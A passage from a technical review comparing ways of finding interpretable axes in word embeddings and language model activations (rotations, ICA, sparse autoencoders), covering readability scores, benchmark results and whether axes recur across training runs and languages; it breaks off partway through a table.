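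DR = (average distance from the intruder to the top words) / (average distance between two top words)

Suppose *cat, dog, horse, cow* and *sheep* are on average 0.4 apart, and the intruder, *lemon*, is on average 0.8 from them. The ratio is then 2. If the top words were unrelated, the intruder would be about as far from them as they are from one another, and the ratio would be close to 1. Park and colleagues repeated the calculation three times for each axis and averaged over all axes.

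| Axes | Number | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Sparse codes | 3,000 | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Sparse codes, non-negative | 3,000 | 1.081 | 1.074 |
| Quartimax, orthogonal | 300 | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Varimax, orthogonal | 300 | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax, orthogonal | 300 | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Factor parsimony, orthogonal | 300 | 1.300 | 1.102 |
| Varimax, oblique | 300 | 1.398 | 1.222 |

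The ratios for the original and orthogonally rotated axes can be compared directly because they use the same distances between words and differ only in the choice of top words. The rise from 1.258 to 1.596 therefore means that the top words on the rotated axes are closer together, relative to their distance from the intruders, than those on the original axes. Rotation also raised the ratio for skip-gram embeddings with 50, 100 and 200 dimensions.

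Park and colleagues also printed the top words of five randomly chosen axes from skip-gram before and after the parsimax rotation. Only one of the five original axes had an obvious theme, numbers. Another had *householder, asked, indicted, there* and *ethnic*. After the rotation, all five were coherent. One had *paintings, portraits, painting, drawings* and *painters*, another had American place names, and a third had the function words *that, which, when, where* and *but*. The difference is easy to see, although ten axes are a small sample.

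The averages don't show how many axes improved. If an axis lists the names of months, its top words might be only 0.1 apart and the intruder 0.9 away, for a ratio of 9. About thirteen such axes among 300 would be enough to raise the average from 1.258 to 1.596, even if all the others stayed the same. (This assumes that the score averages the ratios of the individual axes, as the text of the paper describes. The printed formula sums the two kinds of distance separately, which would make tight clusters matter less.)

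### The weight κ and the two ends of an axis

Park and colleagues also varied κ, which sets the balance between row and column complexity. For oblique rotations of skip-gram, the readability score stayed at about 2.0 for every κ up to 0.0001. It then fell to 1.81 at 0.01, 1.25 at 0.1 and 1.17 at 1. (These scores are higher than those in the table because they use the better end of each axis.) Word similarity scores hardly changed, going from 0.422 at κ = 0 to 0.417 at κ = 1.

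This experiment also gives a rough idea of the noise. With κ at 10⁻¹⁵, the criterion is practically the same as with κ at 0, but the score was 2.046 instead of 1.997 for skip-gram and 1.379 instead of 1.442 for GloVe. These differences probably come from the random choice of intruders or from searches that ended in different local minima. Varimax's lead over parsimax on GloVe, 1.289 to 1.261, is smaller than either difference, so it is weak evidence that varimax is better. Parsimax's lead on skip-gram is about twice as large as the noise.

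A reader may be able to interpret either the positive or the negative end of a rotated axis. After the parsimax rotation, the average ratio was 1.596 at the positive ends and 1.499 at the negative ends. But the two ends of the same axis were rarely both readable, and their ratios had a correlation of −0.73. For example, one axis had *october, july, april, september* and *june* at the negative end and *criticizes, excelled, tended, much* and *criticized* at the positive end. On a few axes, the two ends contained words that often occur next to each other, such as *depends* and *rely* at one end and *on* and *upon* at the other.

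The size of the values helps show which end of an axis to read. The average absolute value of an end's top words correlated at 0.85 with its distance ratio. When Park and colleagues chose the end with the larger values on each axis, the average ratio for parsimax rose to 2.442. They didn't report this figure for the original axes or the sparse codes, so it can't be compared with the 1.089 in the table.

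### Performance on other tasks

Readable axes are less useful if the embedding gets worse at everything else. The table gives some skip-gram results. The first column of scores shows correlations with human similarity ratings, and the others show accuracies. For the last four tasks, classifiers used the average of the word vectors in each text or phrase.

| Vectors | Similarity | Meaning analogies | Grammar analogies | Film reviews | Question types | Baseball or hockey | Noun phrases |
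|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.741 | 0.920 | 0.960 | 0.812 |
| Sparse | 0.390 | 0.640 | 0.594 | 0.751 | 0.910 | 0.955 | 0.836 |
| Sparse, non-negative | 0.384 | 0.566 | 0.480 | 0.761 | 0.918 | 0.960 | 0.829 |
| Parsimax, orthogonal | 0.374 | 0.668 | 0.652 | 0.744 | 0.922 | 0.956 | 0.819 |
| Varimax, oblique | 0.422 | 0.673 | 0.624 | 0.755 | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.820 |

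As expected, orthogonal rotation left the first three scores unchanged. The others changed slightly, which is possible because some classifiers, such as random forests, split the data along one coordinate at a time. The drop from 0.960 to 0.956 on the sports texts amounts to about three of the 796 texts.

Sparse codes did slightly better on two of the four classification tasks but lost accuracy on analogies, especially when their values couldn't be negative. This fits Templeton's finding that short codes lose much of the information used to solve analogies. Oblique rotation improved word similarity but made grammatical analogies worse. There is a good argument for rotation on these tasks, since 300 rotated axes did about as well as 3,000 sparse ones.

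### Why the ratio disagrees with human readers

The sparse codes scored below even the original axes, the opposite of what the human tests found. Either the sparse codes in this experiment were unusually bad, or the distance ratio doesn't measure what people respond to. There are several reasons to doubt the ratio.

Park and colleagues don't say whether they measured distances for the sparse codes between the codes themselves or between the original 300-dimensional vectors, and the choice could change the result a lot. Suppose the top words of an axis have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other in the dense embedding, and the intruder has a cosine of 0.1 with them. The distance ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Two sparse codes often share few non-zero values, so all the cosines between codes may be lower. If they are 0.2 and 0.02 for the same six words, the ratio is 0.98/0.8 = 1.2, even though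 a reader would see the same list and find the intruder just as easily. If Park and colleagues used the codes, the low ratios may therefore reflect the geometry of sparse vectors instead of the quality of the axes. Oblique rotation also changes the cosines, so the same doubt applies to its scores, though probably less.

The fix would be to take the top words from each method but measure all the distances in one embedding. Ideally, that embedding would be trained on different text, so that quirks of the original text wouldn't affect the score.

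Even then, Şenel and colleagues' objection to scores based only on the embedding would apply. They point out that people can group *snail*, *tractor* and *tortoise* because all three are slow, or *sun*, *lemon* and *honey* by colour. An axis for slowness would get a poor distance ratio, since a tractor has little else in common with a tortoise. Axes that point at dense clusters therefore score better than axes that pick out one property across many kinds of things, although finding such properties is one reason to want interpretable axes.

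The set of axes differed too. Faruqui and colleagues tested only a few high-variance axes, while the distance ratio covers all 3,000. Some of those may have non-zero values for very few words. If an axis has fewer than five positive values, its "top five" includes arbitrarily chosen words with a value of zero. This can't be the whole explanation, because Templeton's readers also did well on randomly chosen sparse axes.

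Besides the ratio, the automatic category-based score also put rotation ahead, with parsimax scoring higher than sparse codes on skip-gram. In their survey, Madsen and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure interpretability and recommended testing both whether explanations help people and whether they reflect the model. Park and colleagues make a convincing case that rotation improves on the original axes, but their evidence that rotated axes are more readable than sparse ones is much weaker. A simple experiment is still needed that shows the same people top words from both kinds of axis, in random order and without saying which is which.

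### A total that no rotation can change

Zobnin proposed a different automatic score and proved that no rotation can improve its average. At first sight this contradicts the results above.

The score starts from word vectors of length 1. Write Wᵢₖ for the value of word *i* on axis *k*, and Wᵢ · Wⱼ for the cosine between words *i* and *j*. The score of axis *k* is

sₖ = Σ Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all pairs of words, including each word with itself. It is high if similar words have similar values on the axis.

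Now add up the scores of all the axes. The only part that depends on *k* is Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ, and adding this product over all axes gives the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ. The total is therefore

Σ sₖ = Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

which is the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of words. An orthogonal rotation doesn't change any cosine, so it can't change the total. If it makes one axis better by this measure, the others must get worse by the same amount.

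Zobnin uses matrices to prove that rotation leaves the total score unchanged. If A = WᵀW, the scores are the diagonal entries of A². After a rotation Q, they are the diagonal entries of QᵀA²Q, which have the same sum (the *trace*). He then maximises the score of the first axis, which gives the top eigenvector of A. Repeating this for the remaining axes gives the singular value decomposition, which is PCA without the centring step. His formula for the score of a single direction *q*, (qᵀAq)², is correct only if *q* is an eigenvector. In general the score is qᵀA²q, but both formulas have the same maximum, so his conclusion holds.

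The toy embedding of three animals, three tools and *saddle* shows what the score measures:

| Axes | First axis | Second axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 11.52 | 13.48 | 25 |
| After a 45-degree rotation | 9.14 | 15.86 | 25 |

The second axis after the rotation has the highest score, but it is the least readable of the four because it mixes animals and tools. *Cat* and *hammer* both have a value of 0.71 on it. The score counts all pairs of words, so it is higher for axes like this one, where every word has a large positive value, whereas a person looks only at the few words at the ends.

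Zobnin's theorem is correct, but it applies to this score, not to readability in general. It doesn't cover his own experiments with Russian embeddings, where he calculated the score from the top 50 and bottom 50 words of each axis. Those words depend on the rotation, so the step of summing Wᵢₖ Wⱼₖ over all axes no longer works.

The distance ratio is not proportional to Zobnin's score, although Şenel and colleagues describe it as "effectively proportional". If it were, the average distance ratio would be the same for every orthogonal rotation, but it rose by 27 percent in Park and colleagues' experiment. Both scores are calculated from the embedding alone and are higher when words with high values on an axis are similar. But the distance ratio uses only the top five words and an intruder, and divides one average by another, whereas Zobnin's score is a sum over all pairs of words. The theorem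 is therefore no argument against rotating embeddings to make their axes readable.

### Sparse autoencoders against rotated axes

Researchers have since compared the two approaches on language models. They try to explain *activations*, the vectors that a model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer. Most of the work below uses the *residual stream*, the vector that every layer takes as input and adds its output to.

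In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of sparse autoencoder atoms with a model's own axes, random directions, principal components and independent components, using 150 directions of each kind. The model was Pythia-70M, a small one with six layers and 512 numbers per token, and their main autoencoders had 1,024 atoms.

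Readability was scored automatically. GPT-4 was given five pieces of text that strongly activated a direction and wrote a description of what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on ten other pieces of text, half of them strongly activating and half random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The first five atoms in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57. The best of them was described as responding to the number 5 and to some names, so a high score still leaves much unexplained.

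Sparse autoencoders clearly gave the most readable axes in the early layers. Independent components were the best of the alternatives and about equal to the autoencoders in layer 4. In the last layer, the autoencoders had hardly any advantage. The model's own axes were no more readable than random directions, a control that the category studies of GloVe lacked.

Dictionaries with fewer atoms than the activations' 512 dimensions had about the same readability scores as larger ones, so adding atoms didn't make individual atoms more readable. The extra atoms did let the dictionary rebuild more of the activations, which is also valuable. But the readability advantage over PCA and ICA must have come from something other than the number of atoms. The obvious candidates are the sparsity penalty and the freedom to use directions that aren't at right angles.

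These results are from 2023 and a very small model, and the ICA baseline may have been weak. Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA on only about 4 million activations because it converged slowly. Liu and Han (2026) add in *ICA Lens* that the comparison relied on a standard program that often fails on language model activations. A few tokens have extremely long vectors, and a few components never converge, so the program rejects the whole layer. On the small language model GPT-2, the usual procedure succeeded for only 2 of 12 layers with a million activations.

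Liu and Han made three changes. They scaled every activation to length 1, accepted a result once 95 percent of the components had settled, and reduced the number of components when fewer than that settled. With the first two changes, the method succeeded on 10 of the 12 layers. They then applied it to GPT-2 and to two newer models with about 2 billion parameters each, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.5.

To check readability, Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model. An expert looked at the text that most activated each component, proposed a label and tested it on sentences that should or shouldn't activate the component. The expert labeled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, and a second expert supported 121 of those labels fully and six in part. This is good evidence that independent components are readable, but Liu and Han didn't test sparse autoencoder atoms or random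 directions the same way. The experts could also revise a label until it worked, which makes the test easier than predicting activations from a fixed description.

They also applied ICA to the models' embedding tables, where each token has one fixed vector, as in skip-gram or GloVe. In Qwen's table of 248,320 tokens, *king* and *queen* both have large values on a component for royalty. *Queen* also has large values on a component for women and another for words starting with Q. ICA therefore finds separate axes for spelling and meaning, even though it has no more axes than the embedding has dimensions.

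For a numerical comparison, Liu and Han used *sparse probing* from SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Suppose the task is to recognise articles about world news. The test works as follows:

1. Average each axis's values over all the tokens of an article.
2. Choose the *k* axes whose averages differ most between world news and other articles in the training set.
3. Train a linear classifier on those *k* axes alone, and measure its accuracy on new articles.

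If a few axes are enough, they must concentrate the relevant information. Across eight datasets, independent components were competitive with published sparse autoencoders and consistently ahead of principal components. They also beat small Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. A larger dictionary gives the test more axes to choose from, which makes the result for ICA stronger. For Gemma 2, one of the published dictionaries has about 16,000 atoms, while ICA provides at most 2,304 components, or 4,608 if the two ends of each are counted separately.

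Another SAEBench test measures whether setting the axes most closely linked to one class to zero harms recognition of that class more than of other classes. ICA did better when a small or moderate number of axes were removed, and the autoencoders caught up with or overtook it when more were removed. Liu and Han cite *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) as a warning that this test is sensitive to its settings, and they don't rely on it alone.

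ICA and sparse autoencoders find axes that only partly overlap. Liu and Han looked for the sparse autoencoder atom closest to each independent component. Among the components they had labelled, the median cosine with the closest atom was about 0.43, and the highest in each model was about 0.7. By a rough calculation, the closest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the overlap is greater than chance but far from complete. Liu and Han recommend ICA for a first look at a model that takes little compute, and sparse autoencoders for finer detail.

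### Against labelled directions and simple baselines

Someone who knows which concept they want can use labelled examples to find a direction for it, as Densifier and DensRay do for word embeddings. A good dictionary might already have an atom for the concept, which would make this unnecessary.

The benchmark AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 models with two tasks: recognising a concept in a text, and steering the model to write about it. For recognition, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it, which is nearly what DensRay computes from a large balanced word list. For steering, prompting the model worked best. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either task. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists this study among several that found they performed poorly in applications.

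Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers do better with a dictionary's values than with the original activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes the design. The main experiments used Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and published dictionaries, and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated them on a Llama model. Besides using only the last token of a text, they tried taking each atom's highest value over all the tokens, which seemed to give sparse autoencoders an advantage. Much of that advantage disappeared when they compared sparse autoencoders with classifiers that learn which tokens' original activations to combine, so that part had come from using the whole text rather than from the dictionary.

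Other studies have had more positive results. According to the survey, these needn't contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, which atoms they select, and which classifier and baseline they use. For example, Gallifant and colleagues (2025) compared dictionary values with the original activations of the last token only. The survey also notes that the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to this choice, since no experiment has isolated its effect. A fair comparison must at least use the same tokens for both the dictionary values and the original activations.

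Simple baselines have also cast doubt on the readability scores. *Sanity Checks* trained autoencoders with 73,728 atoms on Gemma 2 activations and compared them with three versions whose training was restricted. The first kept the atoms fixed at random directions. The second fixed the part of the network that decides when each atom is active. The third let the atoms move but kept each one's cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

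The third version did nearly as well as full training. A language model wrote a description of each atom, and another used the description to guess which texts would activate the atom. Half the texts did, so random guessing would score 0.5. For one autoencoder design, the fully trained version scored 0.90 and the restricted version 0.88. In sparse probing with a single atom, even atoms fixed at random matched full training at one setting, with an accuracy of 0.70. The paper suggests that with tens of thousands of atoms, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

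But an atom that stays "near random" can still move a long way towards a concept. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. The versions with fully random parts also did worse on several tests. They explained about 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the same design after full training. On a test that tries to change one fact about a subject, such as a city, without changing others, they scored around 0.6, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. So training does improve the dictionary, and the paper presents its results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

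### What supporters of sparse autoencoders reply

One reply is that these comparisons test the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for using them to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. A labelled direction has an advantage when the concept is known, because the labels define what it should measure, but it can't be used to find new concepts.

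Supporters can also point to how some atoms behave. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on activations from text, but the atom for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge. Other atoms responded to the same concept in several languages. Increasing an atom's activation changed the model's output in ways that fitted its label. If a label matched an atom's few top texts only by chance, it would be unlikely to fit images and the model's behaviour too. However, Templeton and colleagues chose their first detailed examples because they were easy to interpret, and they acknowledge lacking rigorous ways to check whether atoms faithfully capture the model's computations.

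The argument from discovery is a good answer to AxBench and to Kantamneni and colleagues. It supports finding axes without labels, but it doesn't by itself support having more axes than dimensions, because varimax and ICA need no labels either. The case for expansion requires evidence that a large dictionary reveals concepts that a rotation misses. Liu and Han found components that match no single atom well, so each method currently seems to miss some of what the other finds.

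## Whether the same axes return after retraining

An interpretable axis can still be an accident of one training run. Embedding training and many of the methods that look for axes start from random numbers, so a second run gives different results. If an axis for cars appears in one run but not in the next, it comes from that run or the method rather than from the language. An axis that appears in every run is more likely to reflect the text. If it also appears in embeddings of other languages, it probably reflects something general about how people use words.

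Studies of whether the same axes return differ in what they repeat. Rerunning the axis-finding method on the same vectors only checks whether the method is reliable. Retraining the embedding on the same text is a harder test, and switching to another text or language is harder still.

An axis that returns after retraining isn't necessarily interpretable. The top principal components of an embedding, for example, can return in every run, but they mainly reflect word frequency and reveal little about meaning.

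### When principal components are unique

Zobnin explains why principal components should survive retraining even though the original coordinates don't. One can write a table of word vectors as

M = UΣVᵀ

where the columns of U are perpendicular and have length 1, V is a rotation, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers called singular values. In the coordinates of the principal components (without the centring step), the table is MV = UΣ. If the singular values are all positive and different, this decomposition is unique up to the order and sign of the axes.

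Suppose two runs produce tables M₁ and M₂ with the same dot products between words, so that M₁M₁ᵀ = M₂M₂ᵀ. Both sides equal UΣ²Uᵀ, which determines U and Σ. The two runs therefore have the same principal coordinates UΣ and differ only by the rotation M₂ = M₁V₁V₂ᵀ.

In practice, the dot products are only approximately the same, so how far the axes turn depends on the gaps between the singular values. Suppose the variances along two principal axes are 2 and 1, and retraining adds a covariance of 0.01 between them. The axes turn by about 0.6 degrees. If the variances are 1.01 and 1, the same change turns them by almost 32 degrees. In a word embedding, we should therefore expect the first few components to return, because their singular values are far apart, and the later ones to mix with their neighbours.

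### When independent components are unique

ICA chooses axes by their distance from a Gaussian distribution, so equal variances don't make the axes ambiguous. If the data are a mixture of independent factors, and at most one factor is Gaussian, the components are unique up to order, sign and scale. ICA can't separate two Gaussian factors, because every rotation in their plane scores the same. It can still recover a single Gaussian factor, because the other factors leave only one direction for it.

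Word vectors seem to meet the condition on Gaussian factors. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to fastText embeddings of seven languages, and every component in every language had a higher kurtosis than a Gaussian variable. The median excess ranged from 12 in Chinese to 30 in English. A search through a Gaussian table of this size (50,000 words and 300 dimensions) could find an excess of about 1.8 by chance, according to the rough calculation in the section on rotation. But the meanings of words aren't independent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that ICA has only one good solution. ICA programs also start from a random rotation, so separate runs can end at different rotations.

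ICA has a theoretical advantage over PCA because its components stay the same when some directions of the embedding space are stretched more than others. The training objective allows such stretching as well as rotation. Stretching changes the principal components, but ICA includes a whitening step that undoes it.

### When a dictionary is unique

Overcomplete dictionaries need stronger conditions. Suppose first that we know the atoms, and that two different codes, each with at most *k* non-zero values, rebuild the same vector. Subtracting one code from the other gives a combination of at most 2*k* atoms that adds up to zero. This is impossible if every set of 2*k* atoms is linearly independent, so under that condition each vector has at most one code with *k* or fewer non-zero values.

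If we also have to learn the atoms, the data must contain them in enough different combinations. For example, if two atoms are always active together in the same proportion, we can learn only their sum.

Arora and colleagues allowed five non-zero values per word, so the first condition requires every set of ten atoms to be linearly independent, which is plausible in 300 dimensions. The sparse GloVe codes of Faruqui and colleagues had about 270 non-zero values per word, so the condition would require every set of 540 atoms to be independent. That is impossible in 300 dimensions, so this argument gives no guarantee for those codes.

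In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove that an autoencoder trained on a random part of the data converges on the same atoms as one trained on all of it. The result holds only if both have the same objective, the data represent the whole population well enough, training approaches the best solution, and all the best solutions share the same atoms. The last assumption is identifiability itself, so the theorem shows what recurrence requires but not that real dictionaries are identifiable.

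### Retraining fastText on Russian Wikipedia

Zobnin tested the prediction about principal components by training two 100-dimensional fastText models on the Russian Wikipedia with the same settings. He scaled every word vector to length 1 and computed the principal coordinates of each model. For each axis, he pooled the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words, because the sign of a component is arbitrary. He then paired the axes of the two models, starting with the pair that shared the most words.

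The singular values of the two models were almost the same. The leading principal components shared many of their extreme words and nearly always kept the same place in the order. The models' original coordinates overlapped much less. The later principal components had very similar singular values, and Zobnin concludes that one can't determine them uniquely with confidence.

Retraining mostly preserves the arrangement of the words but rotates the axes. Şenel and colleagues retrained GloVe and got results consistent with this, although they compared only overall category statistics, not individual axes.

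Some leading components are also interpretable. In a published fastText model trained on the Russian Wikipedia, the first component is about function words, the third about names and the sixth about fairy-tale characters. The fifth contains the names of Wikipedia authors and words from the site's discussion pages. Such an axis could return in every model trained on Wikipedia and still be absent from a model trained on novels. Comparing two runs on the same text can't show whether an axis reflects that text or Russian in general.

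### Independent components in seven languages

Comparing languages is a way to make this separation. Yamagiwa and colleagues used 300-dimensional fastText embeddings of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each trained on its own text. They ran ICA on each language separately and used a dictionary only afterwards, to compare the results. For English and Spanish, they calculated all 90,000 correlations between the two sets of axes over 11,965 translation pairs, then matched axes in order of correlation, starting with the highest.

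Among the 100 best-matched axes, the independent components had clearly positive correlations with their partners and mostly near-zero correlations with the other axes. The first five were about first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Picking the highest of 90,000 correlations would produce some good matches by chance, so the comparison needs a baseline. Principal components matched the same way had lower correlations with their partners, and their correlations with other axes were often well away from zero.

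Yamagiwa and colleagues also matched fastText's axes with those of BERT, whose vectors depend on context. On BERT's axis for ships and the sea, *shore* had large values where it meant the edge of the sea, but a value near zero in the phrase *shore up*. A word's value on this axis therefore seems to depend on its meaning and not just its spelling.

They then ran ICA on five image models, using 100,000 photographs, and matched the components to fastText through the names of the photographed objects. One axis had high values for pictures of bottles and beer in several of the image models, and for the words *beer*, *bottle* and *wine* in fastText. The reference image model was trained on pictures paired with text, which might explain its match with a word embedding, but two of the other image models also matched fastText well.

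Yamagiwa and colleagues called the axes nearly universal because of these results, but their translation test suggests more modest agreement. They translated English words into five European languages by finding the nearest vector, after either matching the axes or fitting a map between the languages to known translations. The table shows the average percentage of correct first choices. For the "distorted" columns, they multiplied each language's embeddings by a different random matrix, which rotated and stretched them.

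| Method | Separate embeddings | Distorted | Pre-aligned embeddings | Distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear map | 84.7 | 55.3 | 78.9 | 51.4 |
| Fitted rotation | 85.0 | 18.7 | 78.4 | 20.2 |
| Independent components | 19.5 | 18.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Principal components | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

Matching independent components works far better than matching principal components, although neither method is allowed to change the axes to fit the other language. But an accuracy of 19.5 percent is still far below 85 percent. Many of the axes must therefore differ between languages or match only loosely.

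Distortion barely affects ICA, as the theory predicts. ICA did better on the second set of embeddings, which Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute to those embeddings having already been aligned across languages. A difference between the underlying embeddings is a more likely reason, because the alignment was a linear map and linear maps hardly affect ICA.

### Which rotation is most readable

Yamagiwa and colleagues also used the distance ratio to compare how readable different axes are for a 300-dimensional English skip-gram embedding. The ratio averaged 1.57 for independent components, 1.26 for varimax, 1.13 for principal components and 1.04 for a whitened version of the original axes. All four sets of axes are rotations of the same whitened table, so the distances between words are the same in each. This avoids the main problem with the comparison between rotation and sparse codes in the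 previous section.

Four Crawford-Ferguson criteria (quartimax, varimax, parsimax and factor parsimony) all scored 1.26 on this table, because the column complexity of whitened data is almost the same under every rotation. Running ICA for longer raised its ratio from 1.42 after 100 iterations to 1.55 after 10,000. An ICA program that stops early can therefore return less readable axes, and perhaps different ones each time.

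### A statistical test of recurrence

In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) tested how often ICA finds the same axes when rerun on the same vectors. For each of English, Japanese and Chinese, they ran ICA ten times on fastText vectors for 50,000 words. This gave 3,000 components per language, which they sorted into 300 clusters by absolute correlation. If ICA always found the same axes, each cluster would contain ten nearly identical copies of one axis.

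Each cluster's score is the average correlation among its members minus their average correlation with all other components. The score is close to 1 for an axis that returns every time. It exceeded 0.8 for 118 of the 300 clusters in English (39 percent), 104 in Chinese (35 percent) and 64 in Japanese (21 percent). Below 0.8, the scores dropped sharply.

Most independent components are therefore unreliable even when the embedding stays the same. This is a serious caveat to the cross-language results, which came from a single set of components per language. Anyone who uses ICA to interpret an embedding should also run it several times. More iterations per run might raise the share of reliable components, since the number of iterations greatly affected readability.

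To compare the languages, Li and colleagues kept the 118 best components of each, including some Japanese and Chinese ones that had scored below 0.8. They then tested which components were related across languages, correcting for the large number of comparisons. Of the 354 components, 120 (34 percent) had a counterpart in at least one other language. These 120 components formed 47 groups, 26 of which included all three languages.

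| English | Japanese (translated) | Chinese (translated) |
|---|---|---|
| *film, gore, cinema* | acting, actor, drama | screening, comedy, costume |
| *war, army, navy* | trench, division, infantry | cavalry, infantry, army |
| *sum, cosine, ray* | multiplication, integer, mapping | equation, vector, tangent |
| *boat, sail, buoy* | fishing industry, fisherman, whaling | fisherman, sampan, whaling |

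These groups are convincing, but a statistically significant match can be weak. A similarity of about 0.15 was enough to establish a group, and 0.11 was enough to add an axis to one. If these are ordinary correlations, a value of 0.15 means one axis explains only about 2 percent of the variance in the other. Passing the test shows that two axes are related, but they may still differ in meaning.

Li and colleagues also asked five people who knew all three languages whether the words in each group belonged together. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.364, where 1 is perfect. This score measures how much the judges agreed with each other, including any agreement that a group made no sense, but the paper treats it as fair agreement between the axes and human judgment.

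The evidence still suggests that some axes are shared across languages. Axes for themes such as war, religion and film recur in languages with very different grammar and writing systems. But these are a minority of the components that ICA produces, and they may recur partly because people write about similar subjects in different languages.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared sparse dictionaries trained with two random seeds at several layers of a language model, and described the training as robust to the seed. Later work with larger dictionaries and other training methods found much less agreement between runs.

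Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting values. The order of the atoms is arbitrary, so they matched atoms between the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

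They paired the atoms twice, once using the autoencoders' *encoder* directions, which help determine when each atom is active, and once using the *decoder* directions, which are the atoms themselves. An atom counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of the atoms met both conditions. For a dictionary of about 131,000 atoms on the larger model Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

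Adding seeds increased the share of atoms with a match only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the atoms in each still had no match in the other eight. Frequently active atoms tended to have matches, although some did not.

Many of the unmatched atoms were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted where it would be active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. Shared atoms were more readable on average, but a good description does not show that an atom will return.

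Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. They attribute the differences between dictionaries from separate training runs to the training objective's many local optima, and say they would have expected these optima to share more atoms.

### What happens with 96 seeds

Two runs are too few to distinguish an atom that usually returns from one that rarely does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). Each had 16,384 atoms and kept the 64 largest values for each token. For every atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had an atom whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

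On average, an atom returned in about 75 percent of the runs, but most were near one extreme or the other. About 52 percent were *stable*, meaning they returned in at least 95 percent of the runs, and 10 percent were *unstable*, meaning they returned in at most 5 percent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

Stable atoms often responded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related words, while unstable atoms more often responded to spelling patterns, such as words starting with *Tro*. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable atoms, compared with 11 percent for stable atoms. Removing a set of stable atoms also harmed reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

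A control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 supports using recurrence as a test. Automatic readability scores could still be high for this untrained model, as in the study by Heap and colleagues, but the share of stable atoms fell sharply.

### Different atoms in the same subspace

An atom may fail to return because different runs represent the same part of the space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues illustrated this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made by adding up eight features at a time from a set of 100. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but their atoms for the other 20 returned only about a quarter of the time.

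The uniqueness condition explains the difference. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so whenever two of the 20 features are active, another pair can produce the same sum. Requiring a short code therefore doesn't determine which directions in the plane are right, even though the data determine the plane itself.

The evidence that this also happens in GPT-2 is suggestive. The main directions of the unstable atoms in one run also described the unstable atoms in other runs well. But the unstable atoms filled the equivalent of about 60 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable atoms. Part of this gap would arise by chance, since there are about a fifth as many unstable atoms. A random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions would also contain, on average, 60 percent of the squared length of any vector. Gerasimov and colleagues accept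 that their experiments don't prove that every unstable atom has this cause.

If the explanation is right, a missing atom doesn't mean the information is missing. Researchers who need reliable results could then compare whole subspaces, but they would lose the single named axes that made sparse dictionaries attractive.

### Making dictionaries more stable

The choice of autoencoder has a large effect. The table shows some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 with 16,384 atoms. The ReLU design penalizes the sum of the values, and TopK is the design used for the 96 autoencoders above. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active atoms, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each atom.

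| Design | Active atoms per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
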